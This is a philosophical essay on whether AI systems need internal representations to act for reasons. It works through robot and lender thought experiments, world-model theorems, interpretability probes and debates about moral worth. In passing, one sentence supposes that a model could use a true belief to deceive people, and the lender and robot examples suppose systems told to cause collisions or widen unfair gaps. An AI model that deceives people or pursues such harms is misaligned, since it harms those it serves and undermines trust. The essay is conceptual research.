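*Coherence* means that the model's judgments fit together. If it represents that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should also represent that the dog is to the left of the cup. Researchers can check this without knowing the facts, but many properties other than truth are coherent too. *Uniformity* means that the same method of reading the representation works across subjects, so researchers can use it where they don't already know the answers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is partly for researchers' convenience, since a model might track truth differently in different subjects.

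*Use* is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. A model that represents a subject as plural should write "are", but what a model does with a true belief depends on its aims. The same belief could help it inform people or deceive them. Even a clear finding that a model uses a representation of danger would therefore not show whether the model uses it to keep people safe.

### Testing the three robots

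With the tape in place, these methods hardly distinguish Robot A from Robot B. A probe that predicts "person" whenever A's tape-sensing state is on would be right on 95% of the training crossings, compared with 80% for always predicting "nobody". A probe on B's detector would do equally well. If researchers ablated either state by keeping it off, the robot would never slow down, and its loss would rise from 330 points to 2,000. If they steered either robot by keeping that state on, it would always slow down and lose 1,000 points.

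Even Harding's test for misrepresentation gives the same result for A and B. A is wrong about whether a person is ahead on 50 crossings, 10 with a person on untaped floor and 40 with tape but nobody ahead. Correcting its state on all 50 would reduce its loss from 330 points to 200, the lowest possible. Correcting B's 50 errors would have the same effect.

Harding's requirement that an intervention leave other properties alone distinguishes the two robots. Nobody can change what A's state indicates about people without also changing what it indicates about tape. Harding suggests looking at inputs where only one of two such properties is present, which here are the 50 crossings on which A is wrong. A's state matches the tape on all 50 and the people on none. If B's errors have nothing to do with tape, its detector should be right about people on 47 or 48 of the 50.

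So these tests favour saying that A represents tape, because they go by what its state responds to now. Dretske's and Millikan's accounts suggest that it represents people, because they go by what made that response worthwhile in training. "Tape" is clearly the better answer for predicting what A will do on a new floor. Either way, A's state represents something and can be wrong about it, for example if a strip of yellow light that looks like tape triggers it.

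B's detector passes all three of Harding's tests for representing people, but it is not much like a belief. It is a single state that is either on or off, and B can't combine it with other states to draw conclusions. C's forecasts are more like beliefs. If C learned them by comparing them with what happened next, they have the function of predicting where things will be. They can cover people, trolleys and forklifts in the same format, and they should be consistent with each other, so that when C forecasts hitting a trolley, it also forecasts that the trolley will be in the way. Ablating the forecasts would leave C unable to tell which speeds are safe.

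The lender has no comparable state. The gap between the two groups' approval rates is a fact about many decisions, and it doesn't vary from one applicant's form to the next. The lender's activity while processing a single form therefore can't carry information about the gap, so a probe couldn't detect the gap from that activity.

The tests are least helpful for the robot with the giant table. A probe could read danger from its wheel command, and removing the command to slow down would stop the robot from slowing. But removing it would have that effect whatever the command stood for, because the command is the robot's output, not something the robot uses to choose that output. Someone who follows Millikan might still say that the command is about danger, if slowing down succeeded in the past because danger was present. Ramsey would presumably say that the command, like the firing pin, is only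 a causal link and not a representation.

Premise 3 is that whatever stands for a consideration and helps produce the act represents that consideration. It is therefore false if "standing for" a consideration just means varying with it, since a thermostat's strip varies with temperature and a relay could vary with almost anything. The premise is plausible if a state stands for a consideration only when the connection between them explains how the system succeeds and the state can be inaccurate. B's detector meets this stronger condition for people, and C's forecasts meet it for collisions. But the stronger condition makes premise 2 harder to establish, as the robot with the giant table shows.

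## Whether reliable behaviour requires representation

The robot with the giant table slows down whenever it should, but it is unclear whether anything in it represents danger. Premise 2 of the representation argument says that a consideration can guide a system only if something inside the system stands for it. One could defend this premise by arguing that any system that responds well enough to its surroundings must contain a model of them, however it was built. Several theorems reach similar-sounding conclusions, but they differ in how much competence they assume and in what they mean by "model".

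### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these theorems comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. A *regulator* is anything that counteracts disturbances, such as an airport's control tower or a hunter adjusting to a pheasant that may fly past at any angle. Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, so the less the outcomes vary, the better the regulator. They proved that the simplest of the optimal regulators responds to events S in the system according to a function

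$$h: S \to R$$

which assigns one response in R to each event. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways, with different outcomes. Shifting a little probability towards the outcome that is more common overall would make the outcomes less varied, so the regulator was not optimal after all. All its responses to an event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and the regulator can drop all but one of them.

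Conant and Ashby call the resulting function a model of the system. They admit that some optimal regulators are not models in this sense, but consider those regulators unnecessarily complex.

This is a very weak requirement for being a model. If the outcome in the warehouse is whether the robot passes near a person at full speed, a robot that always slows down is an optimal regulator, because it never does so. Its response is a constant function of the situation, so it counts as a model of the warehouse. Entropy also doesn't measure whether an outcome is good, so a robot that hit someone on every crossing would regulate just as well.

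Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the theorem's proof gives the regulator direct access to the system's state, so the regulator never has to infer it. The theorem can be repaired for regulators that have only indirect evidence of the state. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves exactly like one that calculates how likely each state is and acts on the result, but Wentworth stresses that it need not do this calculation.

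Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that covers every successful regulator. They start from a safe set of combined system and environment states, which contains no failures and which the two never leave. For each internal state, an observer can credit the system with the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that internal state in the safe set. These beliefs change consistently as new inputs arrive. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept that the doorstop's model is trivial, and that the observer supplies part of the interpretation in every case. A theorem that excludes systems like the doorstop has to assume more than success at one task.

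### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that accept many different goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, written P<sub>ss′</sub>(a), stays fixed. A *world model* is an estimate of these probabilities for every action and pair of states.

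A goal can be a sequence of steps or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs in order or find an engineer and report the fault. The goal depth n is the number of steps in the longest sequence. An agent has failure rate d if it achieves every goal up to depth n at least 1 − d times as often as the best possible agent. If the best agent succeeds 80% of the time and d is 0.1, this agent has to succeed at least 72% of the time.

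Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can work out a world model. Their proof uses either-or queries. Suppose we want to know how often a robot skids when it brakes on a wet patch. We ask it to turn left or right, which serves only as a bet, and then to brake on the patch ten times. It succeeds if it turned left and skidded at most k times, or turned right and skidded more than k times.

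If the true probability of a skid is 0.3, the robot will skid at most twice with probability 38% and at most three times with probability 65%. A good agent therefore turns right when k is 2 and left when k is 3, and we can infer from this switch that the robot skids about three times in ten. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 that never chooses at random has to make the same two choices. Turning left when k is 2 would succeed only 38% of the time, which is below the 0.9 × 62% = 56% that the agent needs.

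Longer goals locate the switch more precisely. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, then

$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-d)}}$$

For P = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 at a depth of 51 and 0.0105 at a depth of 5,001. Greater depth can make up for poor performance, since at a depth of 5,001 even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as possible (d = 0.9) reveals the probability to within 0.032.

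The bound is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, the error at a depth of 51 and d = 0.1 can be as large as 0.0067, almost seven times P. The agent need not have learned whether the event happens once in a thousand attempts or never. Since serious accidents are usually rare, an agent could be quite competent and still carry no useful information about them.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee put no useful limit on the error. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

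A second theorem in the same paper concerns *myopic* agents, whose goals must all be met by the next step. Richens and colleagues construct a myopic agent whose choices are optimal whatever the transition probabilities are. Nobody could learn anything about the probabilities from its choices, so this kind of competence does not require a world model.

Researchers can sometimes extract a model from an agent trained on far fewer goals than the theorem assumes. In one experiment in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026), a simulated two-jointed arm learned, without an explicit model, to move its fingertip to four target positions. The researchers extracted a model of the arm's movements from its learned estimates of how good each action was. New policies trained on this model came close to the best possible performance on three tasks. Across networks of different sizes, the rank correlation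 between an agent's performance and the error of its extracted model was −0.98.

### Agents that cope with changed environments

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves an earlier theorem in which the goal stays fixed and the environment changes. Its example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor cannot experiment by making random decisions. To keep identifying at-risk patients accurately, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

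Suppose an agent is told how its environment has changed and then does nearly as well as the best possible policy. If this holds for a wide enough range of changes, the agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model, meaning that anyone with access to the policy could use it to answer the same questions about cause and effect that the model answers.

The warehouse example shows why correlations are not enough. In training, tape and people mostly appeared together, either because people follow the tape or because managers put tape where people already walk. If someone moves the tape, people will move with it only in the first case. A robot that uses tape to guess whether someone is hidden behind a shelf has to distinguish these cases. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent facing new goals in an unchanged environment may not need to do this, so coping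 with new environments takes more knowledge than coping with new goals.

Richens and Everitt's theorem applies only to agents that can cope with changes to every relevant variable, and only to decisions that don't affect the state that determines the payoff. The second condition excludes most reinforcement learning. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka et al., 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to sequences of decisions in 2025.

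The theorem also assumes that no single policy is best whatever the probabilities in the environment are, and this assumption matters more for the representation argument. If Robot B could see every person perfectly, and passing close to a person at full speed were always to be avoided, then slowing for people would be the best policy in every warehouse. B would still need its detector, but it could respond reliably to people without a causal model or any other information about what causes them to be where they are.

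Where the theorem applies, the robustly optimal agents that best suit Ward and colleagues' behavioural test carry as much information as a causal model. They are therefore harder to use as counterexamples to premise 2.

### Chance, averages and memory

Real agents often choose partly at random, fail at some goals and see only part of their surroundings. Several papers from 2026 extend the results to such agents. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that an agent that chooses at random must still learn its environment, as long as its failure rate is below one half. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

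*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement that an agent do well on every goal with the requirement that it do well on average. Suppose an agent faces bets in which the better side wins 75% of the time. Choosing the worse side reduces its chance of winning from 75% to 25%, a loss of two thirds. If the agent wins 95% as often as it would by always choosing the better side, it chooses the worse side only 0.05 ÷ (2/3) = 7.5% of the time. Such an agent has to distinguish the situations that call for one bet from those that call for the other, at least when the odds are clearly unequal.

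Nayebi applies this to memory. Suppose a warehouse robot sees an empty aisle on two occasions, but on one of them it has just seen a worker step behind a shelf. The robot has to bet on whether someone will appear within a few seconds. If its memory is the same on both occasions, it will bet the same way on both, and will often be wrong on one of them. Good average performance therefore rules out a memory that merges the two cases, provided such cases come up often enough in the tests. Yamin and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that work in several environments without being told which one they are in. When the same visible state requires different actions in two environments, the agent's memory has to differ between them.

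These results require less than a full world model. Yamin and colleagues note that a memory can separate two environments without containing enough information to reconstruct how either works. Nayebi shows that even a perfect record on bets at even odds may reveal only which outcome is more likely, not how likely it is. Recovering the probability requires bets at a range of odds.

### Extracting a model and using one

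Richens and colleagues state that they prove the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. An outside procedure might construct a model from an agent's choices even if nothing inside the agent functions as one.

A version of the table robot shows this. By Nayebi's count, extracting a world model takes roughly as many goals as the goal depth times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For a depth of 50, 5 actions and 20 states, that is 50 × 5 × 400 = 100,000 goals. Engineers who knew the environment could store the correct opening bet for each goal in a table, with directions for carrying out the rest. Anyone who queried the robot would recover the transition probabilities, including how often the robot skids on the wet patch.

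A system could instead store the estimate "skids 30% of the time" and use it for every bet. If researchers changed the estimate to 60%, all its bets about skidding would shift together. Changing one entry in the table would alter only one bet, because no entry stands for the probability that all these bets have in common. The extraction procedure has access only to the two systems' choices, so it cannot distinguish them and therefore cannot test Harding's use condition.

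Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, observes that the term "world model" is so ambiguous that even a policy for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing one. The table has a world model in that sense. If premise 2 requires only this, the theorems support it for very capable agents. But premise 3 then becomes doubtful, because it is not clear that information spread over 100,000 separate bets represents anything.

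A defender of the stronger reading of premise 2 can reply that no real agent could work like the table. The number of goals grows so fast with depth that a network could not store a separate answer for each, so it would have to derive many answers from something they share. Wentworth gives conditions under which this must happen. A regulator receives some evidence, stores as little of it as possible, and is only later given one of many "games" to play. If the games are varied enough, any difference in what the evidence implies about the system will matter in at least one of them. Wentworth proves that the stored information must then correspond exactly to the probabilities of the system's possible states given the evidence. The regulator also uses this information, because its later choices depend on it.

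The proof assumes that decisions are perfect and that nothing superfluous is stored. Trained networks meet neither condition, so the proof does not strictly apply to them, even if we treat the training data as the evidence and the weights as what the network stores. The argument still makes it plausible that a network with many different abilities relies on shared internal models, but it does not show that any particular network does.

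The theorems about memory come closer to supporting premise 2. In both Nayebi's and Yamin and colleagues' set-ups, the past can affect an agent's choices only through its memory, so any difference the memory has to preserve also affects behaviour. In the example of the hidden worker, the robot's memory carries information about the worker, changes how the robot bets, and can mislead the robot if the worker has left by another door. On an account like Shea's, such a memory state is a good candidate for a representation of the worker.

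### Policies with a single task

The 2025 theorem does not apply to any of the three warehouse robots or to the lender. Each was trained on one fixed reward, and nobody can give them new goals. For policies like these, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much an optimal policy reveals about its environment. If every possible environment is equally likely beforehand, the answer is exactly

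$$I(X;\Pi) = n \log m$$

Here X is the environment, Π is the optimal policy, n is now the number of states rather than the goal depth, and m is the number of actions. There are m<sup>n</sup> policies that assign one action to each state. Swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best, so each policy is best in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is best therefore rules out all but 1/m<sup>n</sup> of the possible environments.

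For a robot with 100 possible states and a choice between slowing down and keeping its speed, this comes to 100 bits. Writing down the policy also takes exactly 100 bits, one for each state. A full world model would consist of 100 × 2 × 99 = 19,800 separate probabilities. The policy specifies which action is best in each state, but not why. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about what form this information takes inside the agent.

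An agent that can do many tasks, but not every task, may need only a partial model of the world. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, prove that agents able to carry out a wide range of intentions expressed in language must have partial world models, which cover the actions that can achieve those intentions. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) similarly suggests that an agent may need to model accurately only the transitions that determine whether it succeeds. A robot that can fetch, carry and clean on request might therefore need a good model of doors and shelves but no model of the weather.

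### Whether safety and fairness are in the model

As Nayebi notes, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that never affect whether it achieves its goals. If hitting a person and hitting an empty trolley count equally against a robot, it can do perfectly well without distinguishing people from trolleys. A designer who wants performance to require information about people has to make success depend on them.

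Even then, the theorems concern how the world changes, not what matters about it. A robot that can follow instructions either to avoid a collision or to cause one needs the same information about braking distances for both. A world model recovered from its choices would include the fact that braking prevents an injury, but would not mark this as a reason to brake. In Richens and colleagues' set-up, whoever gives the instruction supplies the goal.

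The model also need not contain harm as a separate item. Researchers decide what counts as a state of the environment, and "someone is hurt" may cover thousands of arrangements of robots, people and shelves. An outsider could use the extracted model to add up the probabilities of these arrangements to calculate the risk of injury. The policy might choose well without adding them up, because it could respond to different parts of the risk in different places.

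The 2025 theorem could cover fairness if the environment's states included a running count of approvals in each group. A lender might then receive goals such as keeping the gap in approval rates below two points over the next fifty applicants, or making it as wide as possible. To succeed at both, the lender's policy would have to carry information about how each decision changes the gap. The original lender, with its small postcode weight, carries no such information. But the new lender would be as good at treating the groups unequally as at treating them equally, and would not need to represent either result as fair or unfair.

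## How much content acting for a reason requires

A lender could narrow or widen the gap in approval rates on request without representing a wide gap as unfair, or unfairness as a reason to decide differently. Whether this matters depends on how much an agent must represent to act for a reason.

### Three levels of content

A driver who brakes because a child is standing at the kerb may represent the *underlying facts*, such as how far the child is from the car. She may also represent the *consideration* itself, that keeping her speed is dangerous, and its *standing as a reason*, that the danger counts against keeping her speed. The same distinctions apply to other cases, including that of Huckleberry Finn, the fictional boy who helps a man called Jim escape from slavery.

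| | Warehouse | Huckleberry Finn | Lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying facts | A person is two metres ahead | Jim talks, reasons and worries much as Huck does | One group mostly lives in certain postcodes |
| Consideration | Going on is dangerous | Jim is a person | Marking down those postcodes is unfair |
| Standing as a reason | The danger counts against going on | His being a person counts against turning him in | The unfairness counts against marking them down |

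An agent can represent some of these without the others. Robot B's detector represents only that a person is ahead. Robot C forecasts collisions, which comes closer to representing danger, but no state in C marks a collision as bad. A thrill-seeker may know that a jump is dangerous and count the danger in favour of jumping. Nate's friend told him only that he had a very good reason to go home, so Nate believed that there was a reason without knowing what it was.

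The levels are also relative. "A person is ahead" is an underlying fact in relation to danger, but it unifies many facts about the camera image. Many different arrangements of limbs, clothes and shadows can make it true, and B's detector groups them together.

Premise 2 of the representation argument requires the agent to have a stand-in for the consideration. Singh's stricter account also requires the agent to represent that consideration as a reason.

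### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim. Huck believes, like everyone around him, that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. He looks for an excuse to keep quiet, finds none, and decides to turn Jim in. When he gets the chance, he can't do it, and he concludes that he is weak-willed and might as well stay bad.

Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, calls this *inverse akrasia*. Akrasia is acting against one's own best judgement, but in Huck's case the judgement is wrong and the action is right. On her reading, Huck keeps noticing things about Jim that give him the impression that Jim is a person like himself. He never thinks this through, but he begins to treat Jim as a friend and, to his own surprise, apologises to him. His reluctance to turn Jim in comes largely from seeing him as a person. Arpaly concludes that Huck acts for a moral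 reason and deserves praise for it, although he does not believe he is doing right. As a review of her book *Unprincipled Virtue* puts it, Huck "cannot correctly represent those reasons as moral reasons".

Arpaly doesn't count every helpful impulse as a response to reasons. If Huck's reluctance were like people's fondness for animals with big eyes, she says, he wouldn't be acting for reasons at all. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett had read the story roughly this way, with Huck as a soft-hearted boy who can't bear to see a man in chains. A boy who merely couldn't bear chains would be just as reluctant to hand over a dangerous murderer, and his squeamishness wouldn't explain the apology. On Arpaly's reading, a single change in how Huck sees Jim explains both the apology and the reluctance.

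It is doubtful whether Twain's Huck is like this. Clarke (2020) argues in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* that a careful reading of the novel supports neither Bennett's lesson nor Arpaly's, especially given the last part, where Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's needlessly elaborate plan for freeing Jim. But Arpaly's argument requires only that a boy like the one she describes be possible, and she has more ordinary examples, such as a student who preaches selfishness with a copy of *Atlas Shrugged* in his hand and then loses sleep helping his classmates.

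She also describes the opposite case. Ron believes that killing people is generally fine but that killing Jews is wrong. He would like to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, but refrains because he wants to do the right thing. Ron represents his consideration as a moral reason and reaches the right verdict, but Tamara's ethnicity isn't what makes killing her wrong. He resembles a robot that slows down only for people in yellow vests and has a sincere moral conviction about vests, but the conviction doesn't make it any more responsive to people.

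Markovits (2010), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, defends a condition close to Arpaly's: a right action has moral worth if the reasons that moved the agent are the reasons that made the action right. Which reasons those are depends on one's moral theory, and Markovits thinks her condition has implausible implications if utilitarianism is true. A utilitarian holds that pulling a drowning child out of a pond is right because it produces the most happiness overall, but hardly any rescuer has this in mind, so the condition would deny moral worth to most rescues. The condition is easier to meet if the reason is more specific. If slowing down is right because someone would otherwise get hurt, an agent that slows for that reason meets the condition even if it has no general idea of safety.

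### Knowing that an action is right

Other philosophers think Huck just happens to do the right thing. In Barbara Herman's well-known example, someone sees a stranger struggling with a heavy load late at night at the back door of an art museum, and helps out of sympathy. Sympathy usually leads to good actions, but this time the person is helping a thief. Herman concluded that a right action has moral worth only if the agent acts from an interest in its being right. Paulina Sliwa argues in *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge* that moral worth requires both a concern for doing what is right and the knowledge that the action is right. Ron has the concern but arguably not the knowledge, because his true belief that he shouldn't kill Tamara rests on a false principle. Huck lacks the knowledge too, so his action has no moral worth by Sliwa's condition.

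A defender of Arpaly can reply that the helper at the museum responds to the wrong feature. The weight of the load doesn't make it right to help a thief, whereas Jim's being a person does make it right to protect him. This reply only partly succeeds. Huck might be just as loyal to a friend who was planning a murder, so to do right reliably he would also have to respond to other considerations and to how they weigh against each other. That is a lot to ask of someone with no concept of rightness, though perhaps not too much, since people often weigh a friend's feelings against the truth without asking which option is right.

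Concern for rightness has its own problems. *One Desire Too Many* reports a common charge that wanting to do right as such alienates people from the ends that deserve their concern. Arpaly's example is Flaubert's Madame Bovary, who takes up charity after an affair ends and loses interest in orphans when her next lover appears. She seems to love the romance of being good. Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, consider wrong actions instead and argue that more than one kind of motive can affect an action's moral worth, which would mean that neither camp has a complete account.

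This dispute is about moral credit. Sliwa could accept that Huck protects Jim because Jim is a person and still deny that Huck deserves moral praise for it. Her condition would then be a requirement for praise, and would leave open whether an agent can act for a consideration without representing it as a reason.

Another way to exclude luck is to require skill. *Acting for reasons* (Mantel, 2013) borrows Ernest Sosa's idea of an *apt* performance, one that succeeds because of the performer's competence. An archer's shot is apt if it hits the target because of her skill, and not because a gust of wind corrected a bad aim. For Mantel, someone acts for a normative reason when they act in accordance with it because they are competent to act in accordance with such reasons. This requirement is meant to exclude deviant causal chains, such as the climber's loosened grip, which Mantel thinks causation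 by beliefs and desires can't exclude. *Determined by Reasons* (Mantel, 2018) allows for both more and less reflective ways of acting for reasons, so Huck could qualify. Errol Lord defends a related view based on know-how.

Competence is relative to conditions. An archer can be competent without being able to hit the target in a hurricane. In the warehouse, Robot A slows for 95% of people as long as the tape is down, just as Robot B does, so someone could call a taped floor the normal condition and credit A with a competence at avoiding people. Rejecting that conclusion means holding that a competence concerning people requires sensitivity to them, not just correlation with their presence. The competence account therefore depends on the distinction between sensitivity and correlation and can't replace it.

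### Taking something to be a reason

Christine Korsgaard sets a stronger requirement, and applies it to all actions done for reasons, not just praiseworthy ones. An agent must recognise a consideration as a reason, and this recognition must move her to act. Korsgaard borrows Thomas Nagel's example of a man who has been conditioned to put a coin in a pencil sharpener whenever he wants a drink and believes a pencil sharpener is in front of him. A belief and a desire cause his action, as they do when a thirsty person turns on a tap, but it is not rational. Korsgaard thinks that even if the conditioning happened to produce sensible behaviour, the man would be no more rational. To be rational, he would have to see the connection between his belief and his desire, and act because he saw it.

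Paul Boghossian holds a similar view about inference. According to his *taking condition*, as quoted in *Who is a Reasoner?*, someone infers q from p only if they judge q because they take the truth of p to support q. But he limits this to conscious, voluntary reasoning and is mainly concerned with beliefs. Applying the condition to Pete, who locks his front door without thinking, would go well beyond what Boghossian claims.

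Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, considers what acting for reasons would take in a machine. He worries about setting the standard too low. Your brain calculates the likely effects of muscle commands whenever you pick up a cup, but you can't reflect on these calculations or experience them, and it would be odd to call them your reasons. Dung therefore combines two conditions:

1. The system has beliefs. These are informational states that it can combine with each other and with different motives, that have parts standing for objects or properties, and that it can sort by kind of situation and revise in the light of new evidence.
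2. The system can reflect on its reasons as reasons, and endorse or revise them as a result.

Dung proposes that the two conditions are together sufficient for acting intentionally and leaves open whether they are necessary. Robot B meets neither. Robot C has states that resemble beliefs, but as described it has only one set of motives to combine them with and can't reflect on anything. On Dung's account, this doesn't settle whether C acts for reasons, because there might be other ways for a system to own its reasons.

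### The regress

In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a dialogue in which a tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles gets the tortoise to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion must be true, but the tortoise still asks why it should accept the conclusion. Achilles adds another premise linking all of these to the conclusion, and so on without end. The usual moral is that drawing a conclusion can't consist in accepting one more premise, so at some point the reasoner just has to infer the conclusion from the premises already accepted.

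The philosopher Peter Railton and others have raised the same problem for Korsgaard's demand. Suppose Robot C slows down when it has a forecast F of a collision. To meet the demand, engineers add a state R₁ that represents F as a reason to slow, and they arrange for the robot to slow only when F and R₁ are both active. Something still has to turn F and R₁ into slowing. If this link may simply be a matter of wiring, the link from F to slowing could have been a matter of wiring too. If it may not, the engineers need a further state, and the list has no end:

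$$F,\quad R_1:\ F \Rightarrow \text{slow},\quad R_2:\ (F \wedge R_1) \Rightarrow \text{slow},\quad R_3:\ (F \wedge R_1 \wedge R_2) \Rightarrow \text{slow},\ \ldots$$

The arrow here means "is a reason to". However many states the engineers add, the last one affects the wheels through a connection that no state represents. If every connection needed its own state, a robot could never begin to slow down, and a person could never begin to act.

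Korsgaard answers that some principles, such as taking the means to one's ends, are part of what it is to act. Anyone who acts is already following them, so nobody needs a further reason to do so. *Acting for a Reason and Following a Principle* (2015) replies that if following such a principle means recognising it as a reason, the regress continues. If it doesn't, people can be guided by something without recognising it, which removes the original grounds for requiring recognition. The paper concludes that acting for a reason doesn't require recognition.

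The regress shows only that in every action, at least one link between a reason and the act works although the agent doesn't represent it. A philosopher could still require exactly one extra state, R₁, without any regress. But the agent wouldn't represent the link from R₁ to the act, so the philosopher would have to explain why the agent must represent the link from F to the act but not this one. The dilemma makes this hard to explain, which gives good though not conclusive grounds for thinking that agents need not represent a consideration's standing as a reason.

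The regress argument applies to the connection between premises and conclusion, not to the consideration itself. The tortoise already has premises and keeps demanding another one about how they connect to the conclusion. Without F, Robot C has nothing to connect to slowing. So the regress doesn't undermine premise 2 of the representation argument, only stricter versions that also require R₁.

Rejecting the demand also does not make the man at the pencil sharpener rational. He presumably keeps inserting coins even though no drink ever comes out, whereas a thirsty person whose tap runs dry looks for another tap. The two cases differ in how the connection behaves when circumstances change, and a competence account can describe that difference without mentioning anyone's view of the connection.

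One might object that Huck does represent Jim's being a person as a reason, through his reluctance. *From duty for the right reasons* offers some support, suggesting that several difficulties about moral worth become easier if moral beliefs don't purport to represent moral reality. If thinking an action wrong is more like being opposed to it than describing it, Huck's reluctance is at least similar to a moral belief. But counting reluctance as representation lowers the standard a long way. It is then hard to see why a robot whose collision forecasts reduce its speed doesn't also "represent" collisions as counting against speed, and a requirement that Robot C can meet so easily no longer excludes much.

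### Animals, infants and footballers

Requiring agents to reflect on their reasons would exclude most animals and all infants. *Who is a Reasoner?* describes a 2002 experiment in which 14-month-olds watched someone switch on a light panel with her head. The infants later copied her if her hands had been free, but not if they had been occupied. It is natural to say that they took her free hands as a sign that using the head was necessary, though they surely had no thoughts about which considerations support which conclusions. The paper also discusses Betty, a New Caledonian crow who had only a straight wire for getting food out of a tube. After failing with it, she used a crack in a plastic tray to bend it into a hook, then pulled the food up. Betty's case is more controversial because some researchers explain her behaviour by conditioning, but it would be strange to settle what she can do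 by defining reasoning as conscious.

Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, proposes a middle position, on which an animal can act for reasons of its own without being conscious of them or having concepts that it can apply to any subject. For Hurley, it is enough that the animal is an intentional agent, which can pursue one end by different means, use one means for different ends, and make mistakes, such as trying something that doesn't work and then trying something else. By contrast, an animal that has learned to associate a place with food will salivate there even if experimenters arrange for salivation to make the food disappear, so it doesn't salivate *in order to* get the food. An ape might reason well about food and badly about everything else, so that its reasons form what Hurley calls "islands of practical rationality".

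If Hurley is right, the answer to Dung's open question is that flexibility and the possibility of error can make a reason belong to the whole system, even without reflection. Robot C can be wrong, but it has little flexibility, because it has one end and can pursue it only by changing its speed. It would come closer to Hurley's standard if it could also steer around people or wait for them to pass, and chose among these options according to the layout of the aisle.

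Hurley's view also gives some reason to doubt premise 2. She thinks that whether an animal has reasons depends on what it can do, and that its inner workings need not mirror those reasons one by one. She dismisses worries about look-up tables as biologically irrelevant. That is reasonable for animals, but engineers could build a small table, so the robot that looks up its speed is still a problem for applying her view to machines.

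Human skill is further evidence against the demand for reflection. Starzak and Schlicht (2023), in *Can affordances be reasons?*, cite Arruda and Povinelli's example of a professional footballer who dribbles to the left of a defender. The player acts for reasons but doesn't stop to endorse them. The same may be true of a chimpanzee that pulls in a banana with a stick, or a driver who arrives home with no memory of the route. In each case something like a belief and something like a desire explain the action, although the agent doesn't consider them as reasons. The footballer, presumably unlike the chimpanzee, could reflect on the choice after the match, but reflecting later can't have guided the dribble. Starzak and Schlicht also point to evidence that people often make up accounts of their own reasons afterwards.

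Factualism, the view that reasons are facts, makes it somewhat easier to attribute reasons to animals. Hans-Johann Glock, whom Starzak and Schlicht count among the factualists, agrees with Dancy that a motivating reason must be something that can also favour the action. On this view, a chimpanzee's reason for using a stick is that it will reach the banana, and the chimpanzee need not have thoughts about its own beliefs. But factualists must still explain how the fact motivates the chimpanzee, and they usually appeal to beliefs and desires or to explicit endorsement, which again require mental content.

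Starzak and Schlicht suggest *affordances* instead. An affordance is an opportunity for action that depends on both the surroundings and the agent, such as a gap that is wide enough for a cat but not for a dog. It is a fact about the world that already indicates an action, so an agent that detects it might not need a separate thought that the gap is a reason to go through. This appeals to enactivists, who explain skilled action without representations. If they are right, an agent could act for a reason that it doesn't represent, and premise 2 would be false. But Starzak and Schlicht present the idea as a research programme and accept that some cognitive relation to the affordance is necessary. When a cat misjudges a gap and gets stuck, some state of the cat must have been wrong about the gap, and many accounts of representation hold that being capable of this kind of error is most of what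 makes a state a representation.

### Many facts, one consideration

An agent may have to represent danger even if it doesn't have to represent danger as a reason. Danger is harder to represent than a person, because a wet floor, a loose load, a smoking battery and a child behind a shelf look nothing alike. A policy could have a separate detector for each and slow down for all of them. It isn't obvious whether such a policy responds to danger or only to separate facts that happen to bear on it.

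A list and a unifying state need different numbers of connections. Suppose a robot can meet 12 kinds of hazard and respond in 5 ways, such as slowing down, steering wide and setting down its load. A policy that connects each hazard directly to each response needs 12 × 5 = 60 connections. One that connects every hazard to a single danger state, which then controls the responses, needs 12 + 5 = 17. To add spilled oil as a thirteenth hazard, training would have to create five new connections in the first policy and one in the second. A real robot would need a mixture of the two, because some responses don't help with every hazard, as with sounding a horn at spilled oil. Huck, as Arpaly describes him, is more like the second policy. His many observations of Jim feed into one impression, which affects both how he talks to Jim and whether he turns Jim in.

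They can also behave differently. Say that slowing down costs 1 point and an injury costs 10, so that slowing is again worthwhile above a 10% risk. A loose load creates a 6% chance of an injury and a wet floor, independently, a 7% chance. A policy with separate triggers, each set to go off at 10%, keeps its speed. The combined risk is

$$1 - (0.94 \times 0.93) \approx 0.126$$

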